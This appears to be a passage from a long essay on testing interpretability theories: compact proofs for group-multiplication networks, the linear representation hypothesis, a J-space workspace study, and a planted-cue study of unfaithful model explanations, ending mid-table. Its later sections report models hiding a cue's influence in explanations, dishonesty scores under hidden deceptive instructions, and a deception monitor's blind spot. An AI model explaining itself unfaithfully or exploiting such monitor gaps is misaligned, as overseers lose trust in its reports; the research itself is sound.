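The interventions had effects in the same direction in both kinds of network, so they were not a severe test of the coset account. Even the oddest result, that the absolute value greatly reduces the loss, occurs in both. Stander and colleagues had counted this result as evidence the matrix account could not explain.

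### The structure that both teams missed

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that explains both sets of observations. In the triangle example, each of the six matrices moves the three corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues use the term *$\rho$-set* for a set of points that a representation $\rho$ permutes in this way. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest useful $\rho$-set is the five evenly spaced points.

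Let $p$ and $q$ be two points from such a set, and let $v$ be a fixed vector. Up to scaling, a neuron's numbers are

$$l(a) = p \cdot \rho(a)v, \qquad r(b) = -v \cdot \rho(b)q, \qquad u(c) = -p \cdot \rho(c)q$$

Each pair $(p, q)$ has a neuron, or a group of neurons that act as one, and all of these neurons use the same $v$.

Each of these numbers is a combination of entries from one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The left input also depends only on which point the inverse of $a$ moves $p$ to, so it is the same for all permutations whose inverses move $p$ to the same point. Those permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that any function that combines entries from a single representation's matrices and is constant on these cosets must have this form.

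Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. When we add up the contributions from every pair $(p, q)$, the inputs $a$ and $b$ only reshuffle the points, so the score for $c$ depends only on the permutation $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$. For the right answer, this is always the permutation that changes nothing. A network that followed the pattern exactly would therefore give the right answer the same lead over the wrong answers for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair would be enough to check all 14,400.

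The pattern also explains why networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation much more often than *sign-standard*, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest $\rho$-set has five points for the standard representation but ten for sign-standard, so a complete set of pairs takes $5^2 = 25$ neurons for the first and $10^2 = 100$ for the second. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest $\rho$-set also predicts which of the other representations networks learn more often. The match is clearest for the most and least common representations, since Chughtai and colleagues described three of the representations as about equally common.

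### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher writes a program $V$ that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and returns a number that the network's accuracy is certain to reach or exceed:

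$$V(\theta, E) \leq \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } E$$

A false explanation can make this number uselessly low but never too high. A program that always returns zero meets the requirement. So does one that ignores the explanation and runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but may take very long. A good explanation should give a bound closer to the true accuracy than other methods that take equally long, or an equally good bound in less time.

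Gross and colleagues demonstrated this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that an attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Testing all 16.8 million possible inputs took about $2^{47}$ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that treated attention and copying separately guaranteed 95.3% accuracy with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Another proof relied on more of the explanation and needed only about a sixteenth as many operations as the first proof, but it guaranteed only 70.2%.

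The guarantee falls because the program must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to whichever values do the most damage. Unlike in causal scrubbing, a false explanation therefore cannot benefit from errors that happen to cancel out.

For the permutation networks, the program of Wu and colleagues does the following:

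1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer is above its highest score for a wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the idealised network's lead is 10. If the differences could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the pair does not count towards the guarantee, even though the real network may well be right.

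### The result for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues applied their programs to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, while the $\rho$-set program took 0.75 seconds, about a third as long. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, because for a group of $n$ elements the running time grows as $n^3$ for brute force and as $n^2$ for the $\rho$-set program. These times do not include the work of finding the explanation.

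The $\rho$-set program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and about zero for most of the others. The coset program guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues wrote no separate program for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

They ran the automatic search for an explanation several times on each network and kept the explanation that gave the best guarantee. Choosing the best attempt cannot make the guarantee false, because the program outputs a valid lower bound whichever explanation it is given.

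A tight bound shows that the idealised network is close enough to the real one to account for its answers, including on the inputs where the two networks differ most. But it does not rule out a rival explanation with an equally tight bound.

### What was refuted, and what survived?

Both teams' claims to have explained the network completely were wrong. The matrix account's scoring rule was also only an approximation. In the $\rho$-set account, the score is a weighted sum of all the entries of the matrix for $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$. The trace is a special case in which the diagonal entries have equal weight and the others have zero weight.

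The coset account is incomplete because it does not determine the neurons' values. In the three-item example, left inputs of 2, 1.99 and 1.98 with right inputs of −2, −1.99 and −1.98 would also cancel only when $j = k$, but the other sums would be so close to zero that the neuron would hardly be useful. The account also leaves out the constant that the network adds to each score and does not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation.

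The earlier observations about single neurons held up. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined, including those that their own explanation does not fit, had neurons that used one representation and were nearly constant on cosets. In this respect, the earlier findings are more general than the explanation that replaced them.

Those exceptions matter because the networks solve the task well. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the $\rho$-set pattern. In some, the vector $v$ varied between neurons. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, so they may have learned a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs $(p, q)$ were missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum. Exceptions were more common in two other groups, at 48% for permutations of four items and 78% for the even permutations of five. A team that studied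 one network in detail could easily have picked one that fitted the pattern and missed the exceptions.

Wu and colleagues do not treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, because a useful bound also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the program does not discard too much information when it assumes the worst case. They concede that their program for the coset account may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation had the same difficulty with loss, for which it gave no meaningful bounds, although it gave useful bounds on accuracy for many networks.

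So the coset program's failure refutes only the claim that the coset account, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, is enough to guarantee the network's accuracy. The failures of the $\rho$-set program led to a stronger conclusion because they then inspected the networks and found that many lacked the structure the explanation requires. This finding refuted the explanation for those networks.

### Later work on groups and modular addition

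In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say that the coset results refuted the claim that all such networks use the matrix algorithm. They try to unite several rival explanations of modular addition by extending the idea of a coset. Their *approximate cosets* are sets of numbers that become neighbours when the numbers are rearranged around a circle. Approximate cosets exist even when the modulus is prime.

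If McCracken and colleagues are right, networks that add modulo 53 may contain something resembling the coset mechanism. That would make these networks a less clean comparison for the interventions than they seemed, though they still could not use the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues described. However, the definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any neuron whose input follows a single wave around the circle will fire on one, so finding that neurons do this adds little to finding the waves. McCracken and colleagues also make a riskier prediction, that the number of different frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus if the network has more than one hidden layer or trainable input vectors. They report that their experiments agree.

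*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect what Chughtai and colleagues saw in single neurons. It proves that for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The theorem also yields a relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. But it assumes that the network uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function and trains on the entire multiplication table, and it does not establish that the neurons' vectors form $\rho$-sets.

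In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could learn about an unfamiliar group from a network trained on it. They tested whether small networks capture concepts such as the identity element, commutativity and subgroups, and found evidence that the networks do in some cases.

### Can compact proofs work on larger models?

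Compact proofs have so far succeeded only on very small networks, partly because researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Crosscoders* might help automate these proofs. They resemble sparse autoencoders, but use one dictionary to rewrite the activations of many layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof and tries it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories.

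A larger obstacle is that errors grow from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify an existing error by a factor of at most $K$ and add a new error of at most $\delta$, then the bound on the total error after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l = K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

With $K = 2$, $\delta = 1$ and no initial error, the bound is 1 after one layer, 3 after two, 7 after three and 15 after four. The real errors may partly cancel, but we can't assume this in the proof unless the explanation gives a reason for it.

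With the crosscoder, much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers reduced this problem by training crosscoders so that one feature at a time dominates each neuron. In the layer they tested, keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. They obtained informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was too weak to guarantee anything.

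## What would refute a general theory of how networks represent things?

Wu and colleagues could count the 45 of 100 permutation networks that did not fit the $\rho$-set pattern because they had trained all 100 and could inspect each one. Nobody can do this for a general theory of how neural networks represent things, because it covers features that nobody has listed, in models that nobody has trained yet. Its supporters also tend to qualify it with "most" or "approximately". Unless they say how many exceptions they would accept and how rough the approximation may be, it is hard to see what result would contradict the theory.

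### What the linear representation hypothesis rules out

The idea that networks encode features as directions predates its name, the linear representation hypothesis. In 2013, researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that such results could be fragile. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test of this kind but under 30% in a larger one.

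Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used it in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method such as a linear probe.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, called the claim about all features the strong version and the claim about some features the weak version. Many researchers hold a view between the two.

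| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| All features are directions | One feature that a network uses and encodes in some other way |
| Most features are directions | A representative sample in which most features are not |
| Some features are directions | A complete search that finds none |

Researchers have already confirmed the weak version many times, and it is practically irrefutable. As Lee and colleagues put it, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying it was not one of the "some". Testing the middle version requires a sample from a population that nobody knows how to list.

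Only the strong version is easy to refute, and only if people agree on what a feature is. If a feature is defined as a direction with a particular function, all features are trivially directions. In the comments under his post, Smith accepts that a mechanism that is hard to describe using such directions would be evidence against the theory. He adds that one could rescue the theory with a vaguer definition of "feature", and calls this a common move.

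### Reading an Othello board

An apparent counterexample to the hypothesis ended up strengthening it. In Othello, two players take turns placing white and black discs on a board. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and tested whether it kept track of the discs anyway. They could read the board from its activations, but they used non-linear probes. Lee and colleagues report that when Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to distinguish white from black, the probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. The network seemed to represent the board non-linearly, which would contradict the hypothesis.

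Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes for a different feature, whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose to 99% in the network's fourth layer.

A little algebra shows how both results can be true. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if White is about to move and −1 if Black is. The disc is white when $m \times t = 1$. Suppose a linear probe could read the colour from $m$ and $t$. Its score $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$ would have to be positive for both kinds of white disc:

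$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$$

Adding these inequalities gives $\gamma > 0$. The same argument for the two kinds of black disc gives $\gamma < 0$, so no such probe exists. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, which would explain why the first study succeeded with one.

This was a risky prediction. The hypothesis implied that the network encoded some description of the board linearly, even though the obvious description had failed, and "mine" and "yours" could have failed just as badly. But a failure would have counted mostly against that particular description, because supporters of the hypothesis could have kept trying others. The success therefore supported the general theory more than a failure would have damaged it.

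### Circles and magnitudes

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gave clearer evidence against the strong version. It found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, a larger language model, arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another.

To see what this contradicts, suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1:

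| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Moving to the next day is a rotation that brings Sunday back round to Monday, which no single direction can do. If "one day later" were a direction, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday would be the same, but the first is (−0.38, 0.78) and the second is (−0.85, 0.19).

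A linear probe would not have revealed the circle. Each day sits at the edge of the group, so a straight line can separate it from the other six, and seven linear probes could identify all seven days perfectly. The similarity between days distinguishes a circle from seven unrelated, perpendicular directions. On the circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have one of −0.90, whereas perpendicular directions would give 0 for every pair.

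One could still describe the circle as two one-dimensional features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, but these are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a multidimensional feature is *reducible* to features with fewer dimensions, and count only irreducible features as counterexamples.

The other counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, updating a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues found that one type, called a GRU, can record a token's place in a sequence by the size of the token's vector instead of its direction. Lee and colleagues describe this as an onion-like code, because the positions form layers at different distances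 from the centre.

A toy version shows why this is a problem for linear methods. Suppose a network stores sequences of three letters, each A or B. It multiplies the first letter's vector by 1, the second's by 0.5 and the third's by 0.25, and adds the results. The total along A's direction then depends on where A occurs.

| Is A in second place? | Possible totals for A |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5, 0.75, 1.5, 1.75 |
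| No | 0, 0.25, 1, 1.25 |

The total for A determines the whole sequence, but no linear probe can read off whether A is in second place. The totals in the two rows alternate, so no single cut-off separates them. Adding the total for B doesn't help, because it is always 1.75 minus the total for A.

Other exceptions have followed. The survey lists spirals for numbers in three language models that add two-digit numbers, and for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for language models built on transformers, although directions approximate some features well. (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also builds more into the strong claim than Smith did, for example that the directions are universal, which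 makes it easier to refute.)

### What the restated theory rules out

After Engels and colleagues published their result, Chris Olah restated the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition from 2022 had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second, which he thought had always been the more important one. It requires two things:

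- **Composition as addition.** To represent several features at once, the network adds their vectors together.
- **Intensity as scaling.** If a feature is present more strongly, its vector becomes longer but keeps its direction.

A circle centred on zero meets both conditions. The angle represents the day, and the distance from the centre can represent how strongly the text suggests that day. So the restatement turned the circle from a counterexample into an example of the theory, as a purely defensive revision would also have done.

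But the restated theory can still be refuted. In the onion-like code, making A's vector longer means that A is at a different place in the sequence, not that A is present more strongly. Csordás and colleagues published this result later that year. It breaks the rule about scaling, so if Olah's version covers all neural networks, it is false. He had written that the field would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense.

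A supporter could reply that the hypothesis was only ever about transformers, but this exception would be arbitrary without a reason for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions layer normalisation, which regularly rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size, as a possible reason for networks to use directions. If that is the reason, adding layer normalisation to recurrent networks should make magnitude codes rarer, and removing it from transformers should make them more common. Researchers could train both kinds of network to test these predictions.

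The restatement is also somewhat loose. Olah allows the zero point to be anywhere, so a circle that isn't centred on zero can still qualify. He considers adding a third condition, that the network can read a feature's intensity with a linear function, but is not confident that it belongs in the definition. He does suggest a useful test, which is whether a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, that is evidence that the days form one continuous feature.

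### Tests since 2024

Some predictions that seemed to support the hypothesis could hardly have failed. Park and colleagues (2024) devised a way of measuring angles and found that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular directions. Golechha and Nandi pointed out that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too, because almost any two directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions. Park and colleagues also predicted a right angle between the direction for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal". According to Lee and colleagues, the contrast that Park and colleagues drew with random directions also largely follows from the number of dimensions.

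Statistical tests can be weak in a similar way. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that attributes such as gender and age line up with directions better than randomly shuffled attributes do. Shuffling destroys every relationship between attributes and activations, so a code that is only partly linear would also pass this test. A non-linear probe on the same activations would be a harder comparison.

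The theory also fits the experiments poorly in one respect, which nobody has yet explained. The mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to the last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. According to the survey, they have found non-linear codes most often in the last layer.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked a more productive question, which is *when* linear codes appear. For a relation such as "the capital of", they looked for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn the subject's activations into the object's:

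$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b$$

In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals. It failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The claim that common relations have a linear code and rare ones don't rules out far more than the claim that some features are linear. A common relation without a linear code would count against it, and so would a rare relation with one. So far the finding is only a correlation, but researchers could test it by adding texts about a rare relation to the training data and checking whether a linear code appears.

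Lee and colleagues propose that nobody should claim a linear representation without naming the model $M$, the layer $l$, the feature $f$ and the data $D$. If $x$ is an input drawn from $D$, $h(x)$ is its activation and $y(x)$ is the correct value of the feature, the claim is that some $W$ and $b$ exist for which

$$\text{average error of } \big(W h(x) + b\big) \text{ in predicting } y(x) \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

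For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, "mine or yours" in Othello passes with an error of 0.01, while "white or black" fails with errors of 0.25 to 0.38. They also want authors to say whether a claim is about readout or use.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues for also naming the set of changes that would leave a representation "the same". For instance, a claim that two features are perpendicular still holds if we rotate the activations, but not if we stretch them along one axis. A claim that a linear probe can read a feature still holds in both cases. Two papers can therefore seem to agree on the linear representation hypothesis while making different claims.

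These proposals make single claims refutable, but a list of claims about particular features in particular layers is no longer a general theory. To turn the list back into a general theory, someone has to specify what proportion of the claims must be true.

### A workspace in language models

A more recent general theory makes many more predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that language models do part of their thinking in a small set of representations that the models could also put into words. Anthropic, which did the research, released the paper on 6 July with a summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

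The idea comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace can hold only a few things at a time.

To look for something similar in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues invented the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

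$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}$$

Combining $J_l$ with the model's last step, which scores the tokens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later. The *J-space* contains every activation that can be made by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. At any layer, it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

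Gurnee and colleagues found these directions by looking for content the model could output in words. They then tested, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the J-space has the other properties of a workspace.

| Predicted property | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Ask the model to think of an item such as a sport, then swap in another | The J-space part of the new item's vector brought it into the top five answers in 59% of trials. The rest of the vector did so in 5% |
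| The model reasons with them | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | The J-space part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, and the rest in 28% |
| Many operations can use the same content | Make one swap, such as "France" for "China", in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The predicted answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
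| Routine tasks do not need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model said that the passage was French and named a French author, but continued it in Spanish |

They also found that the model can put concepts into the J-space when asked. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became the top item in several layers. The J-space seemed to have limited capacity, since only about six words were present at once after a long list of unrelated words.

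### How hard were these tests to pass?

The tests of reporting were fairly easy to pass, as Gurnee and colleagues partly acknowledge. The J-lens picks out directions that make the model output a word, so it would be surprising if swapping those directions did not change the model's output.

The spider experiment was a much riskier test because the model never says "spider", and the lens could have found directions that affect only its words and not its reasoning. The direction for "ant" might contain a little of the answer "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap worked earlier in the network. The researchers also checked whether the other 28% of successes came from a separate route. When they held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the figure fell to 6%.

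The Spanish result looks like the most severe test, because general damage to the model would probably have harmed the routine task too. But the researchers made the swap at the tokens of the question, not those of the passage, so the model may have kept writing Spanish because the passage was still in Spanish. In that case, the result could depend on where the information is rather than on whether it is in the J-space. Swapping at every token would help to settle this.

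They did swap at every token in a related experiment. The model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires counting characters. The swap did not affect where the model broke the line, because the count was not in the J-space during this task. The count's absence is the informative result. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer.

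The results on sharing are weak for such a central part of the theory. Even at double strength, 91 of 192 swaps failed. Failures were most common when the original concept was only faintly present in the J-space, as with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or inside it in a form that the lens misses. Either could be true, but the theory would be very hard to refute if researchers could use these two explanations for any failure.

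The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks has a similar problem. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements barely fell. Translation and summaries got much worse. It isn't obvious that answering exam questions is more automatic than translating. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. With that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments showed.

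One comparison avoids this difficulty because it uses the same problems twice. Removing J-space contents hurt the model's performance on maths problems much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its steps. The theory implies this, because written steps don't have to be held in the workspace. But writing out the steps might also protect a model against many other kinds of damage.

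The theory also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it *would* say should change how it behaves, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, during tasks and trained it to give thoughtful answers to questions about its principles. They then tested it without interruptions.

| Dishonesty score (0 is best) | Original model | After training |
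|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a made-up software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| The same, without ethical words in the J-space | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with hidden deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The same, without ethical words in the J-space | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first task, removing the ethical words undid nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the original model, as the theory implies. The second task supports the theory less. Removing the words raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so over half of the effect did not come from the training.

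### What outsiders made of it

Two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory of the brain's workspace were among the experts Anthropic invited to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they called the finding a landmark but thought an important sign was missing. In the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace or does not, and they call this sudden switch *ignition*. They proposed showing the model stimuli of gradually increasing strength. Representations outside the workspace should respond gradually, while those inside should switch on at a threshold.

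Gurnee and colleagues then ran an experiment of this kind. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to have meaningful contents, the activations jumped from one country to the other.

This test could have counted against the theory, but passing it is less specific evidence for a workspace than it sounds. The jump appeared in the activations as a whole, and the J-space developed it only somewhat faster. As Gurnee and colleagues note, Janiak and colleagues had already found such sharp boundaries in middle layers without reference to a workspace. A network that has to choose between two countries might well develop such a jump even without a workspace.

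Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that a capacity of 25 items was small enough, since people can hold only three or four things in working memory. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 are aspects of the same idea, and that a layer holds only one or two unrelated ideas. They accept this as evidence of a limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

The findings have been only partly replicated so far. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on a model with public weights and included the results in his invited comment. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on another open model. The original paper's title refers to "language models", but its experiments cover only a few large models from one company.

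### Whether the model is conscious

The experiments concern what Gurnee and colleagues call *access consciousness*, which means only that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Inferring consciousness from the J-space requires an extra premise. Dehaene and Naccache supply one when they hold that for information to enter the workspace simply *is* for someone to be conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". Others think that consciousness depends on a living body or on the physical structure of the brain, so for them the J-space does not settle the question. No result from a swap or an ablation can decide between these views, because the people who hold them disagree about what the result would mean.

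When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, the model described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. It did the same when describing a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space seems to help the model write about anyone's experience, so this result is not evidence that the model has experiences of its own.

### Three results that would count against the workspace

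The functional claim does not depend on any of this, and experiments could refute it. At least three results would do serious damage.

One test is to change representations outside the J-space while holding the J-space fixed. On two-step questions, this has so far changed the model's reasoning 6% of the time, compared with 61% for changes to the J-space itself. If the two rates were similar on other tasks or in other models, the J-space would not be the place where flexible reasoning happens.

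The claim about selectivity would be false if removing the J-space harmed flexible and automatic tasks equally, after allowing for difficulty. Experimenters would have to sort the tasks into these two groups beforehand, without looking at the J-space. One possible criterion, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest, is whether the prompt determines what the model has to do with an intermediate result.

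The J-lens chooses directions for their effect on the output, so it is not very surprising that later layers amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions. It would be better to compare them with directions that affect the output equally but do not correspond to words. If many operations could use those directions just as well, the link with words would be an artifact of the method.

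Supporters could answer the first result by saying that the J-lens captures only part of the true workspace. Gurnee and colleagues do regard it as an approximation, partly because it misses ideas that need more than one token, such as "prompt injection". This auxiliary assumption is reasonable but needs a limit. Supporters could state now which additions they would accept, such as directions for short phrases, and agree that anything outside the enlarged space would count against the theory.

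The limit matters in practice because the researchers want to use the lens to spot deception. They do not claim that every harmful plan would show up in the J-space, so a plan outside it would not refute their theory, but a monitor that relied on the lens would miss it.

### Three things to state in advance

A general theory becomes testable once its supporters state its scope, the share of cases it must cover, and the exception that would refute it. They might do this for both theories as follows, though the numbers are only examples.

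| | Linear representation hypothesis | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Middle layers of transformer language models with layer normalisation | Language models above a stated size, from any developer |
| Share | Linear probes do as well as non-linear ones, within two points, for at least 90% of features on a list | Swaps in the J-space redirect at least half of the flexible tasks on a list |
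| Exception | A feature that the model uses, whose vector means something different when it gets longer | A route outside the J-space that works equally well while the J-space stays fixed |

The share turns "most" into something that a sample can contradict. Suppose that researchers pick 50 features at random from the list and find ten without a linear code. If the theory really covered 90% of the list, the chance of at least ten exceptions would be

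$$\sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.025$$

so they could reject the claim at the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight exceptions would not be enough, because a true theory would produce at least that many about 12% of the time.

The result of testing whether features are directions depends on how the list of features to test is compiled. A list taken from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, for example, would leave out the exceptions the test is meant to find, because the method already assumes that features are directions. It would be better to start from tasks the model can demonstrably do, such as putting the months in order, and then look for how it represents the information it uses.

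If the theory fails, the exceptions may have something in common, like the rare relations in Merullo and colleagues' work. Its supporters can then narrow the theory to exclude such cases and test the narrower version on new features and models.

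## How does one plan a refuting experiment from start to finish?

Researchers who test a proposed mechanism have to settle what would count against it, and a good deal else, before they see the result. The decisions are easiest to make in this order:

1. State the claim and its most plausible rival.
2. Derive a result that the claim predicts and the rival does not.
3. List the auxiliary assumptions behind the prediction, with a check for each.
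4. Choose a null model that lacks the mechanism but shares whatever else could produce the result.
5. Fix the site of the intervention, the metric, the threshold and the sample size.
6. Set aside data for the final test, and develop the experiment on the rest.
7. Write down what each possible outcome will mean.
8. Run the final test once.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, followed most of this procedure to test whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, so others still need to confirm its numbers.

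### A planted cause

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model produces the explanation in a further run. The claim to test is that this run uses whatever caused the answer. The rival claim is that the model generates a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by putting the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before each multiple-choice question. X was always a wrong option. Without this cue, the models chose that option about 22% of the time.

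| Model | Rise in choosing the wrong option named by the cue | Explanations that attribute the answer to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

The cue clearly caused many of the answers, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned it. Since a model could use the cue without naming it, we can't tell from the explanations whether the claim or its rival is correct.

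Eftekharizadeh therefore derived a prediction about an intervention on the network's internals. The intervention keeps the answer fixed at X and replaces the cue's internal trace with the one the cue would have left if it had named another wrong option, X′. If the model bases its explanation on the answer alone, the explanation should not change. If it uses the cue, the explanation should move towards the one it would give if the cue had named X′.

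The main measure was the set of probabilities for the next token after "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Let $p$ be the ordinary probabilities, $p^*$ those after the edit, and $p'$ those after changing the cue in the prompt itself. If $u$ is the change in log probabilities that the new prompt causes, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}$$

An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that moves the probabilities as far as changing the prompt does scores 1.

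Several auxiliary assumptions connect the claim to this prediction. Eftekharizadeh checked some of them better than others.

| Assumption | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cue causes the answer | Ask every question with and without it | True for a large share of questions |
| Explanations that seem silent about the cue really are | Search again for mentions and read the candidates | Eight missed mentions in 8,464 explanations |
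| The edit and its controls change the activations by similar amounts | Measure every edit | True for some comparisons only |
| Changing the cue changes only which option it names | None | False, because it also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer |
| The method would detect a cue that the explanation does use | Try it where the cue is known to matter | Done for one of three methods |

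### A control for each kind of evidence

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses some variable. Each could also appear if the network ignored it.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
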